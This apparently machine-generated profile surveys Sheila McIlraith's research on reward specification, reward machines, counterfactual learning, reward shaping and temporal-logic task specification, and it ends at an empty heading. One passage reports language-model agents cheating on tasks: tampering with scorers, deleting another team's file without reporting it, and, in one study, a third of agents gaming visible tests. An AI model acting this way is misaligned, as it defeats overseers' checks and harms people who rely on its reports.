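# Sheila McIlraith's work on reward specification and safe reinforcement learning

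## Who Sheila McIlraith is, and the problem of stating an objective

Sheila McIlraith is a Canadian computer scientist and a professor at the University of Toronto. She studies sequential decision making, or how an AI system chooses what to do over a long run of steps. Since the late 2010s, much of her work has dealt with how a person can tell such a system what to achieve, precisely enough that it does the job without doing damage on the way. These systems mostly learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A person writes the rule that assigns the reward, and the agent has no other description of its task. McIlraith has done nearly all of this research with co-authors, most often Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Parand Alizadeh Alamdari.

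### From logic to learning agents

McIlraith completed a doctorate at Toronto in 1997 under Raymond Reiter, a leading figure in logic-based AI. Her thesis was on diagnosis, or how to reason from a device's misbehaviour to the part that has failed. She then spent a postdoctoral year split between Stanford and Xerox PARC and almost six years as a research scientist at Stanford, before returning to Toronto as a faculty member in 2003. According to her CV, her Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Toronto's Vector Institute dates from 2019, and she sat on a presidential panel on long-term AI futures in 2008–2009. That was well before most of the field took up the subject. She is now an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, sits on the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and holds an AI2050 senior fellowship for a project on theory of mind. Since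 2025 she has also chaired the standing committee of AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which examines the same questions about AI and society every five years. The committee commissions each report and a separate panel writes it. Mike Wooldridge chairs the 2026 panel, according to Stanford HAI, the institute that hosts the study.

In Reiter's branch of AI, a programmer states in logic what each action does and what counts as success, and a program derives the plan. Two of McIlraith's early topics look in hindsight like preparation for the safety work. A solo paper from 2000 dealt with the ramification problem, which is how to work out an action's indirect effects from a description of its direct ones. Two years later, in *Adapting Golog for Composition of Semantic Web Services*, McIlraith and Son proposed software agents that combine web services by following a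 generic procedure, such as one for booking a trip, under constraints that each user adds. Golog is a logic programming language, so both the procedure and the user's constraints have an exact meaning that the agent can reason about. The paper won a Test of Time Award in July 2026. McIlraith recalls a web "increasingly being digested and utilized by agents" in the University of Toronto's *Sheila McIlraith receives Test of Time Award for research on intelligent agents*.

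McIlraith moved into reinforcement learning (RL) later. CAIAC, the Canadian AI association, gave her a lifetime achievement award in 2024, crediting her group with algorithms for both planning and RL in which the objective is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing order in time with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". This work follows fairly directly from her earlier research. Someone used to giving a planner an exact statement of the task would ask why an RL agent, which receives only a number after each step, can't be given that statement too.

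### Public positions

McIlraith has few published remarks on AI safety. At a panel discussion described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*, she said that computer scientists tend to think of safety-critical systems, such as those that run nuclear plants or carry astronauts, and that AI safety "is actually quite different". She set "a higher bar" for herself, saying that AI should promote human flourishing and let people "live with dignity and purpose". This is an aspiration and doesn't provide a test that a system could fail, but it fits her research, much of which is about how an agent's actions affect other people as well as whether the agent finishes its task. Another panellist, Roger Grosse, made the sharper remarks about catastrophic capabilities, including that it is not sufficient for developers to say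 "Trust us".

The profile by Vollick (2023), in *Sheila McIlraith, Vector Institute*, says McIlraith wants AI to be safe and compatible with humans, but that is Vollick's summary. The only full statement there from McIlraith praises CIFAR's funding programme. McIlraith's positions on policy have to be drawn from two texts signed jointly with others. Signing a joint text shows agreement with its general line, but it doesn't show that McIlraith wrote any particular sentence.

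The better known is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), which Science published in May 2024. McIlraith is one of 25 authors. They argue that companies are racing to build autonomous, general-purpose systems while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, and that people could irreversibly lose control of such systems. Their largest request is that major technology companies and public funders put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The research they want includes ways to oversee systems that can produce false but convincing output, ways to understand a model's inner workings, and tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether it would use it.

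Bengio and colleagues want rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They say regulators should require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and give outside auditors deep access to frontier models from the start of development. Developers should bear the burden of proof, in their view, by making safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical device regulation already use this approach. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict autonomy in key social roles, or halt development. Until such rules are in place, companies should publish "if-then" commitments that specify which safety measures they will take if a model shows a given dangerous capability.

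The other text is milder. Eric Horvitz, Vincent Conitzer, McIlraith and Peter Stone wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* for Communications of the ACM in 2024, as a founder and leaders of AI100. It makes ten recommendations:

1. fund research into why AI systems behave as they do, including sudden jumps in ability;
2. spend more on safety, fairness and reliability, and get the largest developers to share more about their methods;
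3. develop audits, laws and regulations so that deployed systems are safe;
4. counter disinformation and impersonation while protecting civil liberties;
5. give university researchers access to computing power, data and models;
6. slow the drain of academics into industry;
7. monitor the effects on jobs, and favour technology that works with people;
8. pursue diplomacy with all countries, authoritarian ones included;
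9. study slow psychological and cultural effects, such as dependence on AI companions;
10. investigate catastrophic outcomes, and bar powerful systems that fail standards of due diligence from deployment.

Horvitz and co-authors concede that the list is "high-level and broad". Only the last item comes near the demands in *Science*. Both make the substantial point that the law should be able to keep a powerful system off the market.

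Critics often object to such statements that attention to extreme risks draws effort away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues answer that this "is not a question of either/or", because present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. Horvitz and co-authors acknowledge a growing divide in the field between short-term and long-term concerns and call both critically important. The answer from Bengio and colleagues is fairly convincing about money, because they set their one-third against spending on capabilities, so the funds need not come out of work on fairness, and they include methods to mitigate bias on their research list. It is less convincing about regulators' time. They want "the most pressing scrutiny" on the few most powerful systems and few hurdles for small, predictable models in low-risk use. A lender's small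 scoring model can discriminate, and a short-staffed agency following this advice might well get to it last. Some remedies, such as incident reporting, address both kinds of harm, but protecting a frontier model against state-level hackers doesn't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan.

In 2020, McIlraith also started the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative at Toronto with colleagues in computer science and philosophy. The initiative places ethics modules inside ordinary computing courses. In one module, students weigh the trade-offs of pandemic contact tracing. Vollick reported in 2023 that the university expected about 7,000 students the following year, and McIlraith's university page now puts annual enrolment in the courses concerned at nearly 10,000. Enrolment doesn't measure the modules' effect, which Diane Horton, David Liu, McIlraith and others have studied in two conference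 papers, one on whether more modules work better (2023) and one on whether the modules have any impact beyond the classroom (2024).

### What an objective leaves out

In the Science paper, Bengio and colleagues write that the reward signal usually fails to capture fully what the designers intended, and that the resulting system pursues the literal specification. McIlraith's technical work deals with this problem.

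*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), a paper McIlraith co-wrote, collects standard examples of the harm an incomplete objective can cause. In one, a robot's only objective is to reach the far side of a room, so it goes through a vase that stands on the shortest path. In another, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent for coffee kills everyone in the shop who stands between it and the counter. Neither robot has malfunctioned. The paper quotes Dario Amodei and co-authors, who write that an objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". Researchers use the term side effect for a change the agent causes that its stated objective neither requires nor forbids.

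Adding the vase to the objective solves the problem for the vase, but someone has to think of it first, and then of the carpet, the cat and the neighbour's parcel. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) attributes the difficulty to the fact that a reward must both specify the behaviour wanted for the task and discourage unwanted outcomes, and the list of unwanted outcomes is open-ended.

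Today's most capable agents, large language models that take instructions in English, still have versions of this problem. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here covers both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent ought to respect. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, and it varied widely among the 20 models tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that two Google models released within a week of each other, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, and an older one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. In one of Faisal's examples, which resembles the vase example, an agent told to free up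 space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The lowest of these figures suggest that developers can train away much of this behaviour, at least in situations like those tested. It is unclear how far that carries over to other situations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate do so. The tasks and models differ from Gray Swan's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a third is still a high rate for agents that had only been told which work would pass.

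### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

McIlraith's group works mostly with simpler agents, for which one can write the whole problem down. The standard description is a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as its square on a grid. An *action* is something it can do there, such as step north. After each action the agent enters a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and receives a *reward*, a number that the reward function computes from the old state, the action and the new state. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number no greater than 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later.

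A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. An optimal policy makes this value as high as possible in every state.

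These definitions let us work through the vase example with numbers. Suppose the robot earns 1 on reaching the far side and nothing before that, the path through the vase takes four steps, the way round takes six, and γ is 0.9. The short path is worth 0.9³, about 0.73, and the long one 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the optimal policy breaks the vase. With γ = 1 the two paths are worth the same, which is the purest case of the indifference Amodei describes, and the vase's survival depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.16 for breaking the vase on the second step would make the detour the better choice, so the problem is easy to fix once somebody has thought of it.

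The agent does not start out knowing any of these values. It has no map of which action leads where, and it learns the rewards by receiving them. *Q-learning* is a classic method for this. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After each step it nudges one entry:

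new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q in the new state) − old Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate and its old one, and the learning rate, α, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the robot steps onto the goal, the entry for that last step rises to 0.5. On the next run, the entry for the step before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, even though that step earned no reward. Over further runs, the entries for earlier steps rise in the same way. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), which McIlraith co-wrote, states that the method converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A table is impractical when there are many states, so researchers replace it with a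 neural network and lose this guarantee.

### Rewards that need memory

All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the current step, which is what "Markov" means here. Many ordinary requests break that assumption. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of fetching coffee and delivering it to an office. The agent should earn 1 for arriving at the office if it picked up coffee earlier, and 0 if it did not. If the state is only the agent's location, both arrivals have the same starting square, action and ending square, so no function of those three things can return 1 for one arrival and 0 for the other. A reward like this, which depends on earlier events as well as the current step, is called non-Markovian.

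Shrinking the building to a corridor of three squares shows what goes wrong. The coffee machine is on the left, the office is on the right, and the agent starts in the middle. Each end square has one exit, back to the middle, so the only decision is which way to turn there. The shortest route is left, back, then right, which takes three steps. But a deterministic policy based only on location must turn the same way every time the agent is in the middle. If it turns left, the agent keeps returning to the coffee machine and never reaches the office. If it turns right, the agent keeps going to the office without coffee. Choosing at random with equal odds delivers the coffee eventually, in seven steps on average, and no other odds do better. More training cannot help, because the policy's input doesn't include whether the agent already has the coffee.

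The agent needs one extra fact, whether it has the coffee yet. With that fact in the state, the middle square becomes two states with a different best action in each, the reward is Markovian again, and Q-learning works as before. A programmer can add this fact by hand, but longer tasks need more such facts, and working out which ones takes some care. The memory has to hold what the task depends on and little else. Recording the agent's entire history would cover everything, but no state would repeat within a run and few would recur between runs, so Q-learning would fail because it learns by revisiting states. Toro Icarte and colleagues supply the memory with a reward machine, a finite state machine that tracks events in the environment and specifies which reward applies at each stage of the task.

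## Reward machines: how they work and what they gain

In the usual RL set-up, the agent receives a reward after each step but never sees the rule that produced it. Hiding the rest of the environment is reasonable, since the designer often doesn't know how it behaves either, but someone wrote the reward function, usually with stages in mind. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that there is little reason to make the agent rediscover those stages by trial and error. They proposed reward machines as a way to write the function so that a learning algorithm can use its structure. A longer paper by the same four researchers, a 2020 manuscript published in a journal in 2022, defines reward machines more cleanly and contains most of the learning methods described here.

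The argument applies only to rewards that somebody programs. Developers also train reward models on human judgements, for instance by asking people which of two attempts at a task is better. These models contain no written stages that developers could reveal. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work, in which a person defines the machine's stages and an algorithm infers from demonstrations how much reward each stage should give.

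### States, events and rewards

To build a reward machine, a designer first lists the events that matter to the task, such as reaching the coffee machine. The 2022 definition then has five parts:

- *U*, a finite set of machine states, each standing for a stage of the task;
- *u₀*, the state in which the machine starts;
- *F*, a set of terminal states, which end the episode (the set is empty for a task that never ends);
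- *δᵤ*, the transition function, which takes the current machine state and the events that have just occurred and gives the next machine state;
- *δᵣ*, which gives the reward function that applies in each machine state.

In a *simple* reward machine, the reward is a number for each combination of machine state and events. In the full version, the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

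The machine gets its events from a *labelling function*, L, which takes each step (the old environment state, the action and the new state) and returns the set of events that the step brought about. Someone normally has to write a new labelling function for each environment and task. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, see this as a serious obstacle to wider use and propose machines whose transitions depend instead on formulas over the raw observation. The 2022 paper also assumes that the labelling function makes no errors, an assumption it describes as unrealistic for many real problems.

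Their running example is a robot in an office building laid out as a grid. The robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on any of the decorations, which break. The reward machine for this task fits in a small table:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | reaches coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
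| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | reaches office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

If the robot breaks a decoration, the reward machine ends the episode without a penalty, so the robot loses its chance to earn the reward of 1 for delivering the coffee. That loss is enough to deter the robot as long as it can still make the delivery. If every route to the office were blocked, breaking a decoration and wandering forever would both earn a reward of 0.

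A policy for this task needs two inputs, the robot's square and the machine state. The next square depends on the current square and the action. That move determines which events occur, and the events and the current machine state determine the next machine state. The current pair and the action therefore determine the probabilities of the next pair and its reward, regardless of what happened earlier. This makes the reward Markovian again over pairs of environment state and machine state, so any standard RL algorithm can learn from it.

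Having a finite number of states also limits how much history a reward machine can store. If two histories lead to the same state, the same later events will produce the same rewards. A reward machine can therefore distinguish only patterns of events that a regular expression can describe, such as sequences, loops, either-or choices, subtasks in any order, and prohibitions like the one on breaking decorations. It cannot count without an upper limit. Four states are enough to distinguish zero, one, two and three deliveries, but no reward machine can check that the robot has delivered exactly as many coffees as people have ordered when the number of orders is unlimited. That requires external memory, which later work adds in the form of a stack.

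In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives by which rankings of policies each could produce in every environment. They proved that reward machines and linear temporal logic (LTL) can each express a task that the other cannot, and found no method that was both dominant in expressive power and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines are nonetheless a convenient common format, because programs can translate several formal languages into them. McIlraith described them in a lecture abstract as a "normal form representation for reward functions".

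### Counterfactual experiences

Learning over pairs of environment and machine states restores the Markov property, but it multiplies what the agent has to learn. Ordinary Q-learning treats a square with coffee and the same square without it as unrelated, so an agent that has learned the way to the office empty-handed has to learn it again when carrying coffee. *Counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM) removes this duplication. After every real step, the algorithm uses δᵤ and δᵣ to compute what the next machine state and reward would have been from each of the machine's non-terminal states. It then updates the agent's estimates as if all of those steps had happened.

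In the three-square corridor described earlier, coffee is on the left and the office is on the right. Suppose the agent starts in the middle with every Q-value at 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, and first moves right, into the office, without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning learns nothing from this move, since the reward and all the estimates are 0. CRM also updates the estimate for the same move in u₁, where it would have earned a reward of 1 and ended the task. The Q-value for moving right from the middle with coffee therefore rises to 0.5 before the agent has ever held any. When the agent does pick up coffee and steps back to the middle, the Q-value for that step rises at once to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, and the agent already favours moving right to the office.

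CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof is short because the imagined steps follow the same probabilities as real ones. They do so only if the machine state doesn't affect how the environment responds. If a robot carrying a full cup moves differently from one with empty hands, the environment state has to include what the robot is carrying, or the imagined steps will be wrong.

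The 2018 paper presented the same idea in the form of *Q-learning for reward machines* (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-table for each machine state and updates all of them after each step. QRM and CRM behave identically with tables, but with neural networks QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an extra input. CRM is much easier to add to existing code, but in one comparison it needed three layers of 1,024 units to match QRM's networks of six layers with 64 units each.

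### One sub-policy for each transition

The second method, *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM), trains one sub-policy for each transition in the machine, such as "get from u₀ to u₁", and a higher-level policy that chooses which sub-policy to follow next. A sub-policy earns a bonus when its transition occurs, so it gets useful feedback long before the agent completes the whole task. If the task requires both coffee and mail, the higher-level policy can learn to fetch the closer one first.

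HRM learns quickly, but it can settle on a suboptimal policy because it optimizes each subtask separately. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the robot and 9 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the robot and 3 from the office. The full trip takes 12 steps via the first machine and 8 via the second. The sub-policy for getting coffee goes to the first machine because it earns its bonus sooner there. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because "get coffee" is a single option that covers both machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that HRM will find an optimal policy, even in the tabular case with unlimited training.

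### Reward shaping

Reward shaping gives the agent small extra rewards along the way, so that it doesn't have to complete the task by luck before learning anything. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that the optimal policies stay the same if the designer assigns each state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step.

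A reward machine makes it possible to compute the potentials automatically. The algorithm treats the machine as a tiny decision problem in which the agent can make any event happen at will, and works out the value of each machine state. With γ = 0.9, u₁ is worth 1, since delivery is one transition away, and u₀ is worth 0.9. The potentials are these values with a minus sign, so −0.9 for u₀ and −1 for u₁, with 0 for the terminal states. The extra rewards are then:

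- a step that leaves the machine in u₀: 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09;
- picking up the coffee: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0;
- a step that leaves the machine in u₁: 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1;
- delivering the coffee: 0 + 1 = 1, on top of the ordinary reward of 1;
- breaking a decoration: 0.9 without coffee and 1.0 with it.

The last line looks alarming, since the robot now earns a large immediate reward for exactly what the designer wanted to prevent. The best policy is nevertheless unchanged. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extras over a whole episode. Each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the two ends:

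shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(start state)

where N is the number of steps. Here the final potential is 0 and the starting one is −0.9, so every policy's discounted return from the start rises by the same 0.9. A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9. One that wanders forever collects 0.09 a step, which with discounting also adds up to 0.9. One that picks up coffee on the third step and delivers it on the sixth gets 1.49, which is its original 0.59 plus 0.9.

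The guarantee requires all terminal states to have potential 0, so a bad ending can't be given a lower potential than a good one. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9, the final step is worth 900 for the first and 109 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward.

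The guarantee covers only the policy that is best under the shaped reward, not the agent's behavior while it is still learning. With all Q-values at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, breaking a single decoration raises the value of that step to 0.45, while an uneventful step before coffee raises its value to only 0.045. The robot may therefore keep breaking decorations for a while. Starting every Q-value at 2, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did in their grid experiments, counters this because untried actions then have even higher values. If a physical robot broke decorations during training, though, the damage would be permanent.

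### The 2018 and 2022 experiments

The 2018 paper tested QRM on several tasks at once. Over 30 runs in the office world, QRM learned to carry out all four tasks optimally, while hierarchical methods converged on worse policies and ordinary Q-learning had not found an optimal policy when training stopped. Toro Icarte and colleagues say this design gave some readers the impression that QRM worked only for several tasks together, so their 2022 experiments also include single tasks. In these, the baseline is standard RL over pairs of environment state and machine state, so it has the same memory as the other methods. Any difference in performance therefore comes from how the methods use the machine's structure.

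In the office world, the agent rotated through four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four marked locations, always without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly reached optimal performance and far outperformed the baseline. HRM was faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. When the agent had only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller, which makes sense because an agent with four tasks can reuse each step more often.

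The second test was a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, such as collecting iron and wood in either order and then using a factory to make a bridge. The researchers ran six trials on each of ten random maps. Rewards are rarer here, and the researchers call Q-learning alone "hopeless". Reward shaping helped CRM and the baseline in both grid worlds but made HRM worse, and the researchers are not certain why.

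In the water world, the agent steers a ball around a box and must touch coloured balls in a given order while they bounce off the walls. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the methods used neural networks instead of tables. Over two trials on each of ten maps, CRM did best across the ten tasks and also on a single task that required touching red, green and blue strictly in that order. Shaping lowered the performance of every method in the ten-task experiment, although in theory it does not change which policy is best.

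The last test used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot with six joints. Its first task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward was 1,000 for each lap, less a small penalty for using force. Averaged over 20 runs, CRM completed about 9 laps by the end of training and HRM about 6. HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, whereas CRM learned to brake in time to turn. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

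The researchers designed a second HalfCheetah task to favour HRM. The robot had to pass four points and reach a fifth, with a large reward only at the end. With HRM, it reached the fifth point in under 90 steps. With CRM, it got there in 120 steps in some runs, but CRM was unreliable. CRM also learns from each action as if the machine were in a later state, which helps only if the robot sometimes does something that would earn a reward in that state, and a robot that can barely move never gets near the last point.

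These comparisons count steps in the environment. In computing time, the ranking is often different, because CRM makes one update per machine state after each step and HRM one per transition. With several tasks, they do so for the machines of every task. The average running times were:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
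| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

In a fast simulator, the baseline could run more than seven times as many steps as CRM in the same time on the ten water-world tasks. That weakens the case for CRM where steps are easy to collect, but the case remains strong for physical robots, where collecting them is hard. The authors reply that much of CRM's extra work can run in parallel, and that on some tasks the baseline doesn't catch up even with more steps. Their HalfCheetah result supports the second point.

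### Later results

Newer methods need far fewer steps than QRM. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi tested an algorithm that learns once how the environment responds to each action and reuses that knowledge for every machine state. On an office map with a penalty of 100 for touching an ornament, the version given the reward machine reached an optimal policy in 3,125 steps on average, against 225,140 for QRM. On another map, a nearby coffee machine led to a reward of 1 and a more distant one to a reward of 1,000. QRM kept returning to the nearby one and took 9.9 million steps to find the optimal policy, while the new algorithm took 5,630. QRM is guaranteed to find an optimal policy only in the limit, with no bound on the number of steps.

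CRM is still in use. *Do It for HER* (2026) applies it to robots with continuous movements and rare rewards, combining it with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by relabelling them as successes at some other goal.

Other researchers have tried to automate the manual work. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write both the reward machine and the code for the labelling function from a plain-English description and an image. They tested the result in a Minecraft-like 3D world whose only built-in reward was for mining a diamond. An agent with the generated machine consistently completed the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond, while the same learning algorithm without it made minimal progress. Part of that gain comes from the machine also rewarding the intermediate steps. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026)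 go further by using a vision-language model to detect the events in images, so the labelling function doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state.

### Badly chosen objectives

None of these methods checks whether the machine rewards the right thing. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may forget to penalise some undesirable change, and that an agent may find unintended ways to collect reward. They concede that reward machines offer no general solution to this, although a designer who uses one may find it simpler to describe behaviour that unfolds over time. In the office example, the decorations are safe because the designer listed breaking one as an event. A cat asleep in the corridor is not listed, so stepping on it changes neither the machine state nor the reward, and if the cat is on the shortest route, CRM will help the agent find that route sooner.

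## Writing tasks in formal languages, and detecting the events they name

A reward machine for delivering coffee is small enough to write by hand, but for larger tasks this becomes laborious, and it is easy to leave out a transition. "Collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory" already needs a separate state for each combination of things collected so far. McIlraith's group has therefore worked on letting people write the task as a formula and having a program work out the states. The formula still refers to events such as picking up coffee, so the reward can be wrong if the software fails to detect those events correctly.

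### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, starts from statements that are true or false at a single step, such as R for "the agent is on a red square". It joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time. "Next φ" means φ holds at the following step. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, means ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. Two more operators follow from these, ◇φ ("eventually φ") and □φ ("always φ").

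Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give examples for a grid of coloured squares, including a task and a safety rule:

- ◇(R ∧ ◇G): reach a red square and then a green one;
- □¬B: never touch a blue square.

An agent completes the task when it reaches green after red. It can break the safety rule at any step but can never finish obeying it, because it might still touch blue later. So if a designer joins the two with "and" and rewards the agent once the whole formula is certain to hold, the agent never receives the reward, even after it reaches green. Writing ¬B U (R ∧ (¬B U G)) solves this by banning blue only until the task is done. Another solution is LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite sequences, which allows a program to evaluate the formula when the episode ends.

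Such formulas are also useful outside reinforcement learning (RL). In a May 2026 paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith use temporal logic to state rules, so that one can check whether systems built on language models follow them.

### Reward machines as a common form

LTL is awkward for some tasks, and other formal languages have their own strengths, but researchers would have to write many learning algorithms if each language needed its own. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) proposed that people write a task in whichever language suits it and that software translate it into a reward machine. The languages include several variants of LTL (one of which refers to the past instead of the future), regular expressions, and parts of Golog, which McIlraith had earlier used for web services.

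To translate the formulas into a reward machine, a program first turns each one into a finite automaton, which reads the events and outputs only whether the sequence so far satisfies the formula. The program then assigns a reward for satisfying each formula and combines the automata into one reward machine that runs them in parallel. Each state of the combined machine records the state of every automaton, so three automata with four states each give up to 64 combined states. The reward at each step is the sum of the rewards for all the formulas that the history so far satisfies.

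That last rule makes it easy to write a formula that rewards the agent too often. Once the agent has delivered coffee, "eventually coffee, and then eventually the office" stays true, so the agent would earn its reward again on every later step. Camacho and colleagues therefore add a clause to their formula for the office task saying that once the agent has coffee, it reaches the office only at the final step. People can find a mistake like this because the language is exact, but they still have to check for it.

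In the worst case, the size of the automata is also doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a formula of length n, that is roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which passes four billion at n = 5. Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice. They measured how fast agents learn from the resulting machines, but not whether people make fewer mistakes with formulas than with ordinary reward code, even though making rewards easier to specify was half the motivation.

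### Tasks that need a stack

A finite-state machine cannot represent "find the treasure, then leave exactly the way you came", because the path can be of any length. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, by Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues including McIlraith (2025), adds a stack, a list of symbols in which only the top one is accessible. Each transition depends on the machine state, the event and the top symbol, and can remove that symbol or replace it with others.

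In their maze task, the machine adds each move to the stack as the agent heads for the treasure. If the agent goes right, right and up to reach it, the stack reads "up, right, right" from the top. On the way back, the agent has to make the opposite of the top move, which is down, and the machine then removes that symbol. The next two moves must both be left, which brings the agent to the exit.

The policy needs some access to the stack, and how much it gets makes an enormous difference to what the agent has to learn. With four directions, a policy that sees only the top symbol distinguishes 5 contents: the four directions and an empty stack. A policy that sees a whole stack of up to ten symbols may face

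1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = (4¹¹ − 1) / 3 = 1,398,101

contents, and a Q-table needs entries for each of them in every square. In the maze, the top symbol is enough, since it alone determines the correct move back. Elsewhere a symbol further down might matter. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for this: solve the task with the full stack, then check whether situations that differ only further down always have the same value and the same best actions. But this requires solving the large problem first, with a limit on the stack's height, so it is of little help on the tasks where the saving is greatest.

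In the experiments, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task in 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes, while the agent that saw the full stack learned it only in the smallest. The researchers also tried counting reward automata, an earlier design by Bester and co-authors that uses counters instead of a stack. Two counters are in principle more powerful than one stack, but they have to store the path as a single huge number. One agent with counters solved the smallest maze. Another, which also learned from imagined counter values, solved none because there were exponentially many values to imagine. On a task from Bester and co-authors' work, which requires visiting one place as many times as another, that second agent did about as well as the top-symbol agent. When the agents had to bring back several treasures one by one, the top-symbol agent succeeded in both mazes tested and the full-stack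 agent in neither.

Seeing a little more of the stack can help. In a delivery task with eight stops, agents that learned a separate sub-policy for each stage improved faster when they saw two symbols, probably because they could also plan for the next stop. When the researchers trained agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight, only those with sub-policies learned to complete the task consistently. In the last test, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then recall, in reverse order, whether each number was odd or even. A neural-network agent with the pushdown machine solved this on both maps. An agent with a recurrent network, which has to learn what to remember, improved on the smaller map but made no progress on the larger one.

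### One agent for many formulas

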